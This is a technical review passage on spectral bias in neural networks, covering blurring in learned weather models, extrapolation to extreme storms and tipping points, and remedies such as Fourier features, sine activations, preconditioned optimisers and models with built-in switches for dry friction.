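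Their mathematical argument also combines two effects. In a network with one layer of tanh units, the gradient from wave k is roughly proportional to

A(k) exp(−πk / 2|w|)

where A(k) is the remaining error in that wave and w is a hidden weight. The exponential is spectral bias proper. But A(k) is small for fine waves simply because those waves are weak. In the two-layer atmosphere, the power of the waves differs by a factor of about a million between the largest and smallest scales, so squared error would give the finest waves almost no weight even if the network could learn every frequency equally fast. Chattopadhyay is also a co-author of the later work in which Ainslie and colleagues found dense networks with the same error at nearly every frequency.

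Spectral bias is nevertheless a popular explanation for forecast failures. The review *Machine learning for climate physics and simulations* (2024) lists instability among the problems it can cause in climate applications, and *Turb-L1* (2025) attributes the failure of long turbulence predictions across several architectures to it.

### A loss that compares energy at every scale

If the small scales go missing because they count for so little, an obvious remedy is to make them count for more. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, add a second term to squared error. They take Fourier transforms of the predicted and true maps, square the amplitudes to get energies, and average the energies of waves with similar frequencies in bins. The full loss is

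L = squared error + μ × average over bins of [1 − (E_pred + ε)/(E_true + ε)]²

where μ sets the weight of the new term and ε is a small constant that limits the influence of bins with almost no energy. As long as ε is negligible, a bin that has lost half its energy adds 0.25 to the average, whether it originally held most of the energy or a millionth of it. The new term ignores the positions of the waves, so a map with the right energies and every vortex in the wrong place would get a perfect score on it. Squared error has to take care of the positions.

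Their first test used ten sine waves with the frequencies from the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues. Training on squared error alone left a mean squared error of 0.202. The new loss reduced it to 0.018 with μ = 5 but gave no improvement with μ = 0.1. The lowest error with the fine-wave penalty from Chattopadhyay and colleagues was 0.081.

The next test was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in one dimension. The forecast error over 100 steps fell from 0.211 to between 0.131 and 0.163, depending on ε. Setting ε to zero gave by far the most accurate energies but the smallest improvement in the forecast.

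In two-dimensional turbulence, a convolutional network trained on squared error became unstable. With the new loss, the same network stayed stable for 900 steps and kept roughly the right energy at every scale, but its maps were no better correlated with the true flow. That is good enough for estimating the statistics of turbulence, such as how often strong gusts occur, but not for predicting where the next gust will be. In three-dimensional turbulence, a larger network reproduced small scales fairly well even when trained on squared error, and the new loss improved the finest scales over 30 steps.

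These results make the loss a promising way to stabilise rollouts. They are weaker evidence about why the small scales were missing, because the new term would help both a network that learns fine waves slowly and one whose original loss barely rewards learning them.

### Blurring as a hedge

Even without spectral bias, a network trained on squared error would blur a storm if it couldn't predict the storm's position. Squared error penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should be and once where it shouldn't, which forecasters call the double penalty. This favours averaging over the possible positions, just as squared error favours averaging over dry road and ice when the network can't tell which is present.

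Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much blurring pays. Suppose the true value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 1, no better than always predicting zero. A forecast with half the variation has an error of 0.75. Fine scales are usually harder to predict several days ahead, so squared error leads a model to weaken them most, and the resulting map looks just like a product of spectral bias.

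To remove this incentive, Subich and colleagues rewrote the loss so that, at each scale, it penalises errors in strength and position separately. They then trained an existing copy of GraphCast further, which took about 26 GPU-days. Training a model of similar size from scratch typically takes about a GPU-year. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy in waves about 1,250 kilometres long. The retrained model had an effective resolution of about 160 kilometres, below which it produced too much variation instead of too little. Its tropical cyclones were about as strong as those in its training data, while the original's were weaker, and the gap grew with time. The two versions placed cyclones equally well.

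A short period of extra training largely removed GraphCast's blur without changing the architecture, which is strong evidence that much of the blur came from hedging. Slow learning may still have contributed. When Subich and colleagues followed the training of a coarser GraphCast, the strength of waves about 400 kilometres long quickly dropped to match how well the model could predict them, then recovered gradually as the predictions improved.

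### Storms stronger than any in the data

Extreme events can also be missing from the training data. Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, which came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, a threshold that roughly corresponds to Category 3–5 cyclones. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained another version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept.

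They tested both on 20 Category 5 cyclones whose central pressures in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals. The control did about as well as a model trained on everything, following the storms' development fairly well but making them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals. When they started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast global weather and storm tracks about as well as the other versions, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

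Spectral bias can't explain the difference between these versions, because they had the same architecture and training procedure. It could still contribute to the weaker bias they all shared, as Sun and colleagues note.

The results were better when strong cyclones in only one ocean were missing from the training data. Models trained without strong storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different processes drive them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well.

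*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using nearly 250,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at one grid point broke the training-period record for that calendar month, though neighbouring points often belong to the same event. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model, Fuxi, mostly beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on ordinary weather. On the records, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft limit.

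Poor extrapolation fits the evidence better than hedging or a lack of fine detail. The gap was widest for short forecasts, when there is least uncertainty to hedge against. A lack of fine detail doesn't explain the gap very well for heatwaves, at least, because they often cover large areas.

### Models trained on probabilistic scores

All the models in that comparison make a single forecast. Many newer ones produce an ensemble of possible forecasts, and some are trained to minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the average distance between the ensemble members and the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of members.

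Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 40 metres per second in one and calm in the other. A blurred forecast of 20 in both towns has a CRPS of 20. If half the ensemble members put the full storm in one town and half in the other, the average distance to the truth is still 20, but the CRPS subtracts half the average distance between members, which is 20, so it falls to 10. Sharp storms in different places therefore score better than one blurred storm.

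Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three such ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones: Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3. GenCast learns by removing noise from examples, while the other two train on CRPS. FGN gave the actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in short and medium-length forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

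These models have largely preserved fine-scale detail. FourCastNet 3 matched the energy in its reference data at every scale, and GenCast fell only slightly short. FGN had more fine-scale energy than the reference, so its storms can't be too weak because of a general lack of fine detail. This doesn't quite rule out blurring within the storms, because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid and barely affect a global average.

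The training data is a more likely cause. ERA5 itself underestimates peak winds in cyclones, and the winds from FGN and GenCast remained close to ERA5's even though both models had further training on data with stronger storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that uses the same method as FGN but also trains on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones and predicts each storm's maximum wind speed as a separate output. Its three-day intensity forecasts were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution American model designed for hurricanes. It did this with a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres, which is too coarse to show the peak winds themselves.

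Sudden strengthening of storms is still hard to predict. For storms whose winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day, Alet and colleagues divided the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. The best previous models scored just under 0.3 and theirs scored 0.5, which still means one miss or false alarm for every correct prediction. They didn't withhold strong storms from training, so it is unclear whether their model could predict a storm stronger than any in its data. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have the same trouble extrapolating as other models, because all of them learn from the same history.

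### Tipping points that are not in the data

Climate tipping points are an extreme case of missing data, because the shift may never have happened in the period with good measurements. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that a model trained only on the current climate can't generalise beyond it, since it has no way to account for changes in the Earth's energy balance, such as those caused by greenhouse gases. If the condition whose drift causes the shift stayed constant in the training data, learning high frequencies faster would not help the model predict the shift.

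A tipping point is easier to forecast if the condition varied while the system was still stable. In the earlier equation dx/dt = h − v − x², a small disturbance to the stable state fades at a rate of 2√(h − v). This rate is 2 when v is 1 below the tipping point, but only 0.2 when v is 0.01 below it. A system that recovers more and more slowly may therefore be approaching a tipping point, and this slowing can be measured before the system has ever tipped. The slowing is also gradual, so a network can detect it without reproducing sharp features.

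Predicting when the shift will come is harder. Suppose the recovery rate is measured as 2 at a distance of 1 from the tipping point and 1 at a distance of 0.25. The square of the rate falls linearly, so someone who knew the form of the equation could extend that line to zero and find the tipping point exactly. Extending the rate itself linearly would put the tipping point 0.75 away from the second measurement instead of 0.25. A ReLU network could easily make this mistake, because such networks become linear far enough outside their training data. Longer training on the same data would not reliably correct it.

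Neural networks have had some success at warning of tipping points and at predicting collapse. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a network on simulated systems approaching several kinds of tipping point. The network then gave early warnings for systems it had not trained on, including in records of past climate shifts. The same year, Ling-Wei Kong and colleagues trained networks on simulated systems with a drifting parameter, using only a few values at which the systems did not collapse. Given the parameter as an input, the networks predicted the collapse that occurred at other values.

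Neither result depends on overcoming spectral bias. Kong and colleagues used reservoir computers, whose internal connections are random and fixed. Training solves for the output weights directly instead of using gradient descent, so the network never goes through a stage where it has learned the low frequencies but not yet the high ones.

Both methods work only if a system nearing a tipping point leaves some trace of this in the data. Random disturbances can tip a system without its recovery slowing first, and a jump in the system's governing law, like the one in the ice-age model, can leave the recovery rate unchanged until the switch.

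Spectral bias should matter more for a network that predicts the final state directly from the drifting condition, because it has to learn a jump. If the training examples come from both sides of the jump, a network that has not finished learning it would predict a gradual decline where the real system collapses. This problem does not arise when all the examples come from the safe side, since the data then contain no jump.

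## Can training be changed so that sharp features are learned sooner?

Several methods make networks learn high frequencies sooner. In tests on sums of sine waves, networks trained with some of these methods learn low and high frequencies at nearly the same rate. A jump is harder because it contains waves of every frequency but is sharp in only one place. A method that speeds up the learning of high frequencies everywhere will sharpen the jump, but it may also add ripples or fit noise far from it. If engineers know where the jump is, the simplest remedy is often to collect more data near it.

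### Fourier features

The velocities 0 and 0.01 are nearly the same input, so a training step that corrects the output at one changes it almost as much at the other. Fourier features, which Yang and colleagues used in their value networks, pull such inputs apart. Before an input v reaches the network, a first step replaces it with sines and cosines of many frequencies:

γ(v) = [cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), …, cos(2πbₘ·v), sin(2πbₘ·v)]

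Each b is a frequency, with one number for every input. If v is a velocity and b = 25, the cosine falls from 1 at v = 0 to 0 at v = 0.01, so the network can easily give the two velocities different outputs.

In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) explained why this works in very wide networks. With higher values of b, the kernel's eigenvalues fall more slowly as frequency rises. They drew the b's at random and found that the spread of the distribution mattered much more than its shape. The network learned fine detail too slowly when the spread was too small and overfitted when it was too large. In one test with 32 training points, the training error kept falling as they strengthened the high-frequency features, but the error on new points was lowest at an intermediate setting.

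They also trained networks on a quarter of an image's pixels and tested them on the rest. Fourier features cut the mean squared error about fourfold for photographs and sixteenfold for images of text. Text consists largely of sharp edges, so the larger improvement there is encouraging for learning jumps. In another task, the network had to output 1 inside a solid object and 0 outside. Fourier features raised the overlap between the learned and true shapes, measured at points near the surface, from 0.864 to 0.973, where 1 is perfect. Like classification accuracy, however, this score does not depend on how abruptly the network's output changes.

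The main drawback is having to choose the spread of the frequencies, which Tancik and colleagues tuned separately for each task. Training the frequencies along with the weights did not help, because the frequencies barely moved from their initial values. A jump also has no particular frequency to tune for. A larger spread allows a narrower slope, and the user has to decide how narrow is enough.

These tasks had two or three inputs. The number of features needed to cover all combinations of frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a random selection contains waves that oscillate along every input. For the block on a rough surface, it would make sense to apply the features only to velocity, since friction does not jump as position changes.

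### Features that act in one place

Fourier features oscillate over the whole range of inputs. Feng, Tang and colleagues let the network weight these features differently at different inputs in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025). In principle, the network could then use high frequencies near a jump and low ones elsewhere. Their network learned high frequencies faster than other networks with the same features. They also propose adding features at the frequencies that are strongest in a partly trained network's output. This should work better for a target made of a few waves than for a jump, whose energy is spread over all frequencies.

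Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, multiplies each ReLU by a triangular window, so that each unit affects the output only in a small part of the input range. Corrections in one part then hardly disturb the others. With ordinary ReLUs, a model with fixed hidden weights took 190,000 times as long to learn the hardest of ten sine waves as the easiest. With windows, it took 4.5 times as long.

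Windows also helped when all the weights were trained. The network with windows learned all ten waves within 4,250 steps of plain gradient descent, while the ordinary network learned only the lowest-frequency wave in the same number of steps. The comparison with fixed hidden weights slightly overstates the benefit of windows, because the ordinary model in that test was too small to represent the fastest wave fully, even with unlimited training.

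Dolean did not test a jump, but local units seem well suited to one because the ripples would stay near it. The windows would still have to be narrow at the jump. They also become impractical with many inputs. With 31 windows along each input, three inputs give about 30,000 combinations and twelve give nearly 10¹⁸.

### Sine activations

Another option is to replace the activation function. A tanh unit outputs very little high-frequency content unless its weights are large, whereas a sine unit outputs a wave whose frequency depends on its weight. Vincent Sitzmann and colleagues introduced a practical version called SIREN in 2020. SIREN typically multiplies the input to the first layer's sines by 30, a factor that plays much the same role as the spread of the Fourier features.

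Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral bias in physics-informed and operator learning*, tested a sine network on a function that jumps from 5 to 1 at x = 0, with different waves on each side. The network's error was 0.047% of the function's size, hardly better than the 0.050% of a tanh network. On a smooth sum of three waves, its error was 66 times smaller. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network built from polynomials had an error of 3.7% on the jump.

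The test probably did not measure how sharp the learned jump was. The 80 training points were about 0.08 apart, and a straight line across the gap containing the jump would alone give an error of about 4%. The reported errors are so much smaller that the test points almost certainly missed this gap. The result does show that both networks could closely fit the points on either side of the jump. The sine network's squared error in the slope was also about 20 times smaller, so it had fewer ripples.

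Sine units can also add ripples. Khodakarami and colleagues used a sine network and a tanh network to solve an equation for a substance that spreads and reacts. When trained with Adam, the sine network had an error of 0.3%, against 14% for tanh, but the squared error in its slope was about 400 times larger than the tanh network's. The tanh solution had almost exactly the right shape but was shifted by a constant, while the sine solution was at the right level but had small oscillations. The tanh solution might be better for a planner that relies on derivatives.

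### Initial weights

The initial weights of a sine network determine which frequencies it starts with. If the network is very wide and only the output weights learn, a frequency's learning speed is proportional to the share of units that start near it. *Understanding the dynamics of the frequency bias in neural networks* (Molina, Petrache and colleagues, 2024) also covers very wide networks whose hidden weights change. The distribution of the initial weights still largely determines the order of learning, so choosing a suitable distribution can remove or control the bias. Calculated learning speeds for networks with three and four layers had a similar pattern.

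Frequencies are usually drawn from a normal distribution, which makes those three standard deviations from the centre about 90 times rarer than those at the centre. With an even distribution up to some limit, the network would learn every frequency below the limit at the same speed, but at a jump the abrupt cutoff would bring back the full Gibbs overshoot. With a distribution that tapers off gradually, the network would learn the highest frequencies later but overshoot less.

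Molina and colleagues suggest matching the initial weights to the frequencies expected in the target. Xu and colleagues found that when all the initial weights were simply made larger, the network no longer learned frequencies in a clear order, but its output fluctuated between the training points.

### Optimisers that use curvature

Preconditioned methods speed up the slow eigendirections by rescaling each step, usually with an estimate of the loss's curvature. In the Levenberg–Marquardt method, the error along an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate

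λ / (μ + λ)

instead of λ, where μ is a setting that keeps the steps stable. On the circle, plain gradient descent learns the wave with k = 100 about 22,300 times more slowly than the wave with k = 1. If μ equals the eigenvalue for k = 100, that wave's rate is 1/2 and the rate for k = 1 is almost exactly 1, so the difference falls to a factor of two.

With μ = 0, this becomes the Gauss–Newton method, which shrinks the error at the same rate in every direction that it can compute reliably. It has to leave out directions with extremely small eigenvalues, which tend to be the highest frequencies. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* tested both methods on a sum of three sine waves. Under Gauss–Newton, the errors at different frequencies fell at almost the same rate until the kernel began to change substantially, after which preconditioning helped much less.

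The most striking gains come from physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a known equation instead of fitting measurements. Khodakarami and colleagues compared several optimisers on the KdV equation for shallow-water waves. L-BFGS and SS-Broyden estimate the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, while SOAP uses an approximation that needs less computation.

| Optimiser | Relative error, tanh | Relative error, sine | Training time, tanh |
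|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.25 | 0.064 | 3 minutes |
| Adam, then L-BFGS | 0.081 | 0.0018 | 16 minutes |
| SOAP | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 24 minutes |
| SS-Broyden | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 42 minutes |

Changing the optimiser helped much more than changing the activation function, even though the SS-Broyden networks had only a third as many parameters. The extra time matters less than it seems, because SS-Broyden reached an error of 1% in just over a minute and Adam with tanh never reached it. The weaker results with L-BFGS show that spectral bias can persist under methods that use curvature, because a rough estimate of the curvature corrects only part of the imbalance. For networks that represent images, *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) also reports that a curvature-based method can compete with Adam.

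These results may not carry over to learning a machine's behaviour from recorded data. The equations contain no measurement noise, and their solutions have no jumps. SS-Broyden also cannot yet train on small batches of examples, which makes it hard to use with large datasets.

Preconditioning can also make a model worse on new data. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* reports that Levenberg–Marquardt reached a lower test accuracy on handwritten digits than first-order methods. On a modular addition task, a transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton stalled at 45% accuracy on new examples, while one trained with Adam reached 100%. In both cases, switching to a first-order method after the initial phase restored the accuracy.

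The proposed explanation is that preconditioned methods stay near the regime in which the kernel barely changes. If so, they might fail to find the most efficient way to represent a jump, which is to move a few hidden units to the right place. Starting with a preconditioned method and finishing with Adam, the reverse of the usual order for physics-informed networks, might therefore work better for a jump.

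### More data near the switch

Sampling more densely around a sharp feature speeds up learning there. Suppose half the training examples come from the switching band, which covered 2.5% of the velocities in the earlier example. The band then has 20 times the density it would have with even sampling, and the rest of the range has about half. Basri and colleagues' rule is that learning time scales as k²/p, where k is the frequency and p is the density of the data. The network should therefore learn a given frequency about 20 times as fast in the band and half as fast elsewhere. After the same amount of training, the slope would be about 4.5 times narrower than with even sampling.

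Collecting more examples near the switch also narrows the gap between the nearest examples on either side of it, which changing the optimiser or activation function cannot do. This requires knowing roughly where the switch is and being able to collect data there, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on an icy road. When the location is unknown, one can train a first model and collect more examples where its errors are largest, though if the measurements are noisy, some of the largest errors will just be noise.

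Counting each existing example in the band 20 times has a similar effect on learning speed without new data. But it adds no information about the gap, and the network will also fit the noise in those examples sooner.

The opposite weighting is also common. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) gives examples in densely sampled regions less weight, so that the theory for evenly spread data applies. This would cancel most of the benefit of sampling the switching band more densely.

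### Losses that favour high frequencies

Yu and colleagues also propose changing how much each frequency counts in the loss. If the loss multiplies the squared error at frequency k by k²ˢ, high frequencies get more weight when s is positive and less when it is negative. On the circle, where learning times grow as k², setting s = 1 should cancel the bias. That choice is roughly the same as fitting the function's slope instead of its value.

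In Dolean's experiments, ordinary ReLUs learned all ten sine waves at speeds within a factor of 2.2 when the loss was equivalent to the squared error in the slope. With ordinary squared error, the speeds differed by a factor of 190,000. Adding windows to the slope-based loss overcorrected, making the lowest frequency the slowest to learn by a factor of 11. A preconditioner reduced that factor to about 4.

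Slope-based losses have a problem with jumps. The amplitude of wave k in a jump is proportional to 1/k, so multiplying the squared amplitude by k² makes every wave count equally. There are infinitely many waves, so the total is infinite, which is consistent with a jump having no finite slope. With a finite sample the total is finite, but the fastest waves, which noise affects most, dominate it. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* also warns that losses with high-order derivatives can make training unstable.

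The spectral loss used for turbulence is less extreme because it compares energies in relative terms. Khodakarami and colleagues applied it to images of an air jet containing shock waves. For three of four architectures, it reduced the error in the energy spectrum by a factor of three to six but raised the ordinary error by 2–8%. As with turbulence, a more accurate spectrum does not guarantee that the shocks are in the right places.

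### Training on what is left over

In multistage training, a second network learns the residual of the first, a third learns the residual of the first two combined, and so on. The final prediction is the sum of all the networks' contributions. Each stage scales its residual up to a normal size, so small errors have more effect on training. In 2024, Yongji Wang and Ching-Yao Lai used this method to reduce errors nearly to the limits of double-precision arithmetic.

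If the target is a jump such as sign(x) and the first network replaces it with a slope of half-width 0.1, the residual is close to zero outside the slope but still close to 1 right beside the jump, so magnifying the output does not help there. Magnifying the input can help, because multiplying x by 10 makes the slope ten times wider. If each stage then makes the slope ten times narrower with the same amount of training, three stages make it a thousand times narrower. A single network that follows the k² rule would have to train a million times as long to do the same. This calculation assumes noiseless data with enough examples inside each new slope, so real gains would be much smaller.

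*Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers* (2026) tests a related idea, in which a network corrects a prediction several times. Giving high frequencies more weight at each successive step reduced the error to 0.039, from 0.051–0.070 when the weight stayed fixed, and reduced the high-frequency error to 0.24, from 0.60–0.88. Learning the coarse shape first therefore seems useful, as long as training then goes on to the detail.

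### The price in noise and robustness

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 evenly spaced samples of sign(x) between −π and π, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and fits every wave up to frequency K and none above it. Its mean squared error then comes from the missing part of the jump and the fitted noise.

| Highest frequency K | Half-width of the slope | Missing part of the jump | Fitted noise | Total error |
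|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.079 | 0.0203 | 0.0004 | 0.021 |
| 141 | 0.011 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 | 0.006 |
| 499 | 0.003 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | 0.011 |

Beyond about K = 141, sharpening the jump adds more error than it removes. Nearly all the added error lies far from the jump, where the function is flat and fast waves are unnecessary. A model that used the fast waves only within 0.1 of the jump would confine the extra noise to about 3% of the range.

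Stopping early normally gives some protection against overfitting to noise, because gradient descent fits much of the signal before it fits the high-frequency noise. Gauss–Newton removes this protection because it learns the same share of every frequency at any given time, so stopping early reduces the fitted signal and noise by the same proportion.

High-frequency sensitivity may also make a model easier to fool. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues studied image classifiers trained either with added noise or on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong output. Both methods made the classifiers more robust to high-frequency corruptions but less robust to low-frequency ones, which suggests that suppressing sensitivity to high frequencies has drawbacks too. The link to spectral bias is indirect, because the study concerned frequencies within an image, while spectral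 bias concerns how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes.

An attacker can't do much with small ripples in a model with few inputs. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.02, whereas small changes to thousands of pixels in an image can add up. But if the ripple has a frequency of 200, it can change the slope by as much as 2, which could easily send a gradient-based planner in the wrong direction.

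Near a real switch, a small change in the input should change the output a lot, so a model of friction or contact should not aim for low sensitivity everywhere. When testing a remedy, it helps to measure both the error in the switching band and the error in the slope outside it, since a method can reduce the first while greatly increasing the second.

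## Can the switch be built into the model?

A network that learns high frequencies quickly still approximates a jump with a steep slope. An alternative is to build the jump into the model, so the network only has to learn smooth functions. Spectral bias then does little harm and may even help. The hard part becomes locating the switch, because misplacing a sharp switch can be worse than blurring it.

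### Finding the switch in recorded motion

Murari and colleagues first locate the switching surface in recorded trajectories, then train a network whose output can jump only at that surface. They assume that the surface is flat, so it is a line if the state has two variables and a plane if it has three.

To locate the surface, they estimate how fast the state is changing at each recorded moment. For the block on a rough surface, this includes the acceleration, which jumps when the block reverses. They fit a polynomial to a short window of readings and take its slope, which averages out some of the noise. The search then has four steps:

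1. Subtract each estimate from the next and keep the largest differences (the top 2% for dry friction and 0.5% for the ice-age model).
2. Collect the readings around these differences as candidate points. Some lie near the switch, while others come from noise or from ordinary curvature.
3. Draw a line or plane through a few candidates chosen at random, and count how many others lie close to it. Repeat this 20,000 times and keep the winner, a method called random sample consensus (RANSAC).
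4. Refit the winner to the candidates close to it.

The search works only if a real switch stands out. Murari and colleagues prove that, on average, the difference at a switch exceeds the difference elsewhere if

κ|R| > 2β + α + σ‖c‖√d

Here κ is the size of the jump, and R is the share of it that appears between one estimate and the next. α and β allow for the trajectory's curvature. In the last term, σ is the noise in each reading, ‖c‖ is how much the estimation amplifies it, and d is the number of state variables.

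The sampling matters because estimating a rate of change magnifies noise. With readings 0.01 time units apart, a simple difference between the readings on either side multiplies the noise by 71. A window of 11 readings reduces this factor to 9.5 at best. A longer window would reduce it further, but would also include more curvature and spread the jump over more estimates.

The margin is narrow in the ice-age model, where the extra carbon dioxide term makes the rate jump by only 0.14. With the window of 51 readings that Murari and colleagues chose, the jump changes consecutive estimates by at most about 0.004. The noise term is about 0.003 when σ is 0.01, and 0.014 when σ is 0.05. These figures are consistent with their results, which also show why they needed RANSAC instead of an ordinary least-squares fit to all the candidates.

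| Noise σ | Error in the plane's angle, least squares | Error in the plane's angle, RANSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60° | 0.29° |
| 0.01 | 41.7° | 0.10° |
| 0.05 | 51.2° | 44.7° |

At the highest noise level, the recovered plane is useless. With the noise fixed at 0.05, recovery became reliable as the jump grew, although the success rate did not rise steadily. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so RANSAC can sometimes find a switch that does not meet it.

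### Switches that leave no trace

No method of this kind can find a switch that the recorded motion never crosses. If every recording shows the block sliding forwards, friction is always −0.5 and can't be distinguished from a constant backward push, which wouldn't reverse if the block slid backwards. A trajectory that touches the switching surface and turns back shows no jump either, because the same law applies before and after.

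Slow crossings are also harder to locate. The state's distance to the surface is smaller than the noise σ for a time of roughly σ/v, where v is the speed at which the state approaches the surface. For the block, this speed is the acceleration. With noise of 0.01, the block's direction is ambiguous for about one reading if it reverses with an acceleration of 1, but for about 20 readings if the acceleration is 0.05. The jump may be easy to detect in both cases, but the estimate of where it happened is much poorer in the second.

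### A network that can jump in only one place

Once they have the surface, Murari and colleagues give the network an extra input z, which is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The network is otherwise continuous in the state, so its output can jump only where z changes. They prove that such networks can approximate any piecewise-smooth law as closely as desired right up to the surface, which no continuous network can do.

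The extra input also removes the high frequencies from the friction law. With z = 1 for forward motion, the block's acceleration is

−q − cp + A cos(ωt) − μ(2z − 1)

Murari and colleagues also supply cos(ωt) as an input, so the law becomes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with no sharp features left to learn.

A network given z can still learn false jumps if it is able to jump elsewhere. One test used an oscillator whose drag changes sign at two known positions. One network could jump only at those positions. Another received the same information but contained units that could jump anywhere, and after training on noisy data it had false jumps elsewhere.

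### Dry friction with and without the jump

The main comparison is with a smooth neural ODE, which had the same trajectories and time inputs but no z. The table gives the errors without noise. The jump models used the lines and planes that the search recovered.

| System | Model | Parameters | Error in the law, overall | Error in the law, switching band | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
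| Dry friction | Jump | 521 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Dry friction | Smooth | 8,705 | 0.087 | 0.417 | 0.035 |
| Ice ages | Jump | 448 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| Ice ages | Smooth | 8,899 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

The true friction force is +0.5 or −0.5, so a model that predicted zero friction throughout the band would have an error of 0.5 there. The smooth model's 0.417 is only slightly better. The test grid contains just two velocities in the band, about 0.025 on either side of zero, and an error of 0.417 at those points corresponds to a slope with a half-width of about 0.15. Such a slope would by itself give an overall error of 0.079, most of the smooth model's 0.087.

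The smooth model did much better on the ice ages. Its error in the band was 0.027, while a model that predicted the midpoint between the two laws would have an error of 0.07. Smooth networks therefore don't always miss a jump as badly as this one did with friction.

It is also unclear how much of the friction error comes from spectral bias. The data had no noise or hidden variables, and 900 training trajectories should be enough to locate the jump far more precisely than 0.15. But training lasted only about 4,000 steps, and Murari and colleagues do not report whether more steps would have narrowed the slope.

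Weight decay is another possible cause. The training trajectories lasted 0.1 time units, so an error of 0.5 in the acceleration changes the velocity by at most 0.05. Friction errors therefore add little to the loss, and even weak weight decay can outweigh them. The decay in this experiment could produce a half-width of about 0.1, according to the earlier formula for a network with one hidden layer. The smooth model had three hidden layers, which should reduce the effect.

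The comparison has other limits:

- Murari and colleagues trained each model from a single random seed.
- The systems have two or three state variables, one flat switching surface and simulated data.
- The training losses differed. The jump models for friction had extra terms for the size and direction of the estimated rates of change, while the smooth model was scored only on its trajectories. Murari and colleagues say that the extra components did not help the smooth model.
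- The rollouts used different solvers. The one for the jump models could find crossings and follow Filippov's rule along the surface.
- All these models received the frequency of the periodic push. When a jump model for friction received a set of random frequencies instead, its error in the law rose from 0.006 to 0.041, even with the true switching line.

The friction models also had the relation dq/dt = p built in. Without it, the jump model's rollout error was about nine times as large, so the jump is only one of several pieces of physics that made these models accurate.

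### A sharp switch in the wrong place

If the switch is in the wrong place, the model applies the wrong law everywhere between the true surface and the learned one. For the block, it gets the direction of friction wrong there. This is an error of 1, twice the worst error of a slope.

A sharp switch has a lower mean squared error than a slope centred on the true switch only if it is misplaced by less than a sixth of the slope's half-width. A switch misplaced by δ adds an amount proportional to δ to this error, and a slope of half-width w adds the same amount when w = 6δ. The smooth friction model's slope had a half-width of about 0.15, so a sharp switch would have to be within about 0.025 of the true one to do better.

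With noise of 0.01, the search placed the friction line within 0.005 of its true position, well inside this limit. With noise of 0.05, the line was off by 0.033 in one version of the experiment and 0.048 in the other, and tilted by about 1.3°. The error in the band rose to between 0.48 and 0.55, about as bad as having no friction there, compared with between 0.18 and 0.28 with the true line.

Rollout error did not reveal the problem. In one version, the model with the misplaced line had a lower rollout error (0.087) than the model with the true line (0.125). This may be chance, since there was only one seed, but it is another reason to check the switching band separately.

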